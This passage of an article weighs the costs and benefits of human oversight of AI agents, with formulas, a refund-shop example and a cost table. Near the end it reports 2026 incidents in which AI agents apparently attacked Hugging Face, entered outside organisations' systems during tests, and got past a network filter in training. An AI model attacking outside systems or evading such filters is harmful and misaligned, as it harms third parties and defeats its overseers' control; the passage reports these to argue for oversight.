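$$\frac{p_{\min}-\sigma_{\text{raw}}}{(1-\sigma_{\text{raw}})\,c}$$

If the agent handles 90% of requests correctly, the same supervisor would have to review 86% of them to reach a target of 96%. Even if he reviewed every request, the shop could not reach 98% without a better agent or a better reviewer. The formula assumes that he never changes a correct refund to a wrong one and that the requests he reviews are no riskier than the rest. If he used a good risk ranking to choose which requests to review, he could review fewer.

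Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before somebody has to step in:

$$T = \frac{C - p_{\min} - \lambda H}{\mu}$$

In the formula for how long a system can run before someone should step in, $C$ is the best quality the system can deliver, $\lambda H$ is the quality it loses because the workflow is complicated, and $\mu$ is how fast quality declines. If a desk with a simple workflow starts at 97% quality, needs at least 94% and loses half a percentage point a month, someone should step in within six months. The formula overestimated the time by about 20% in simulations, so five months would be safer. It also assumes a gradual decline, so the desk should test quality again whenever it installs a new model.

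His rule for how much work to delegate is harder to accept. It makes the amount proportional to $\sigma_{\text{raw}}\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{raw}}(1-\sigma_{\text{raw}})}$, which peaks when the agent succeeds 75% of the time. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would therefore get less work than one that succeeds 30% of the time. Azevedo explains that review rarely finds errors in very reliable work, but that is a reason to review less of the work rather than to delegate less of it. He tests the theory only in simulations built on its assumptions, so the most useful part for the shop is the distinction between raw and corrected results.

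The shop could loosen its gate in steps, for example by raising the limit from €200 to €300 for a random half of customers. If raw errors on refunds between those amounts cost less than the supervisor's time, it could extend the change to everyone. It should allow time for complaints to arrive, because it may not learn of a bad refund until weeks later.

### The account for 1,000 runs

A full evaluation measures lost successes, extra time and prevented harm in money. Suppose a firm tests an agent on 1,000 runs without oversight and 1,000 with it. A successful run is worth $50, each run takes four minutes longer with oversight, and an hour costs $60.

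| | Without oversight | With oversight | Effect of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 900 | 860 | −$2,000 |
| Extra time | None | 4,000 minutes | −$4,000 |
| Harmful actions | 5 | 1 | 4 fewer |

Oversight costs $6,000 and prevents four harmful actions, so it pays if the average harm exceeds $1,500.

The result depends heavily on the price of time. If a person reads for only one of the four minutes, and the other three are waiting time that costs the firm $6 an hour, the extra time costs $1,300 instead of $4,000. Oversight is then worth its cost if the average harm exceeds $825.

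The count of harmful actions is the least certain result. If oversight made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about one time in five. The fall in the success rate is better established, at between one and seven percentage points. A trial of this size therefore measures oversight's effect on task success more reliably than its effect on harmful actions.

### Harms too rare for a trial

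The average harm is even harder to measure, because a few very large harms can account for most of it. Suppose 99 in 100 harmful actions cost $200 and the other costs $240,000. The average is then about $2,600, and oversight gains the firm about $4,400 per 1,000 runs. But a trial with five harmful actions has a 95% chance of containing only small ones. The firm would then put the average harm at $200 and conclude that oversight loses $5,200 per 1,000 runs. It would need about 60,000 runs without oversight for a 95% chance of seeing at least one large harm.

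Incidents at AI developers in 2026 suggest how large such harms can be. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that a group of the company's agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents nine days after it began, and later paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting some security tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent in training got past a network filter. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

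Pauses like these are expensive even without counting the damage to outsiders. If two weeks without training idled only 50 people at $60 an hour, it would cost the $240,000 in the example. Oversight that costs $6,000 per 1,000 runs would then pay for itself if it prevented one such pause in every 40,000 runs.

The incidents don't show how often a refund agent would cause that much harm. They happened during training and testing, some of it designed to measure hacking skill, and a refund agent may have neither the skill nor the access. The shop can estimate its own worst case from what the agent's permissions allow. If the payment tool rejects anything above €500 and limits the daily total, the shop knows in advance the largest possible loss from refunds.

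Limiting the gate to actions that could do great harm also removes most of its cost. Suppose these actions occur in 5% of the firm's runs, and the gate slows and spoils those runs at the same rate as before. It then costs about $300 per 1,000 runs and, if it still stops four in five of the $240,000 harms, saves an average of $9,600.

This works only if the firm knows which actions are dangerous. An agent that finds its own way to an outside system may never use a tool on the firm's list, so limits on which systems it can reach have to apply to every run.
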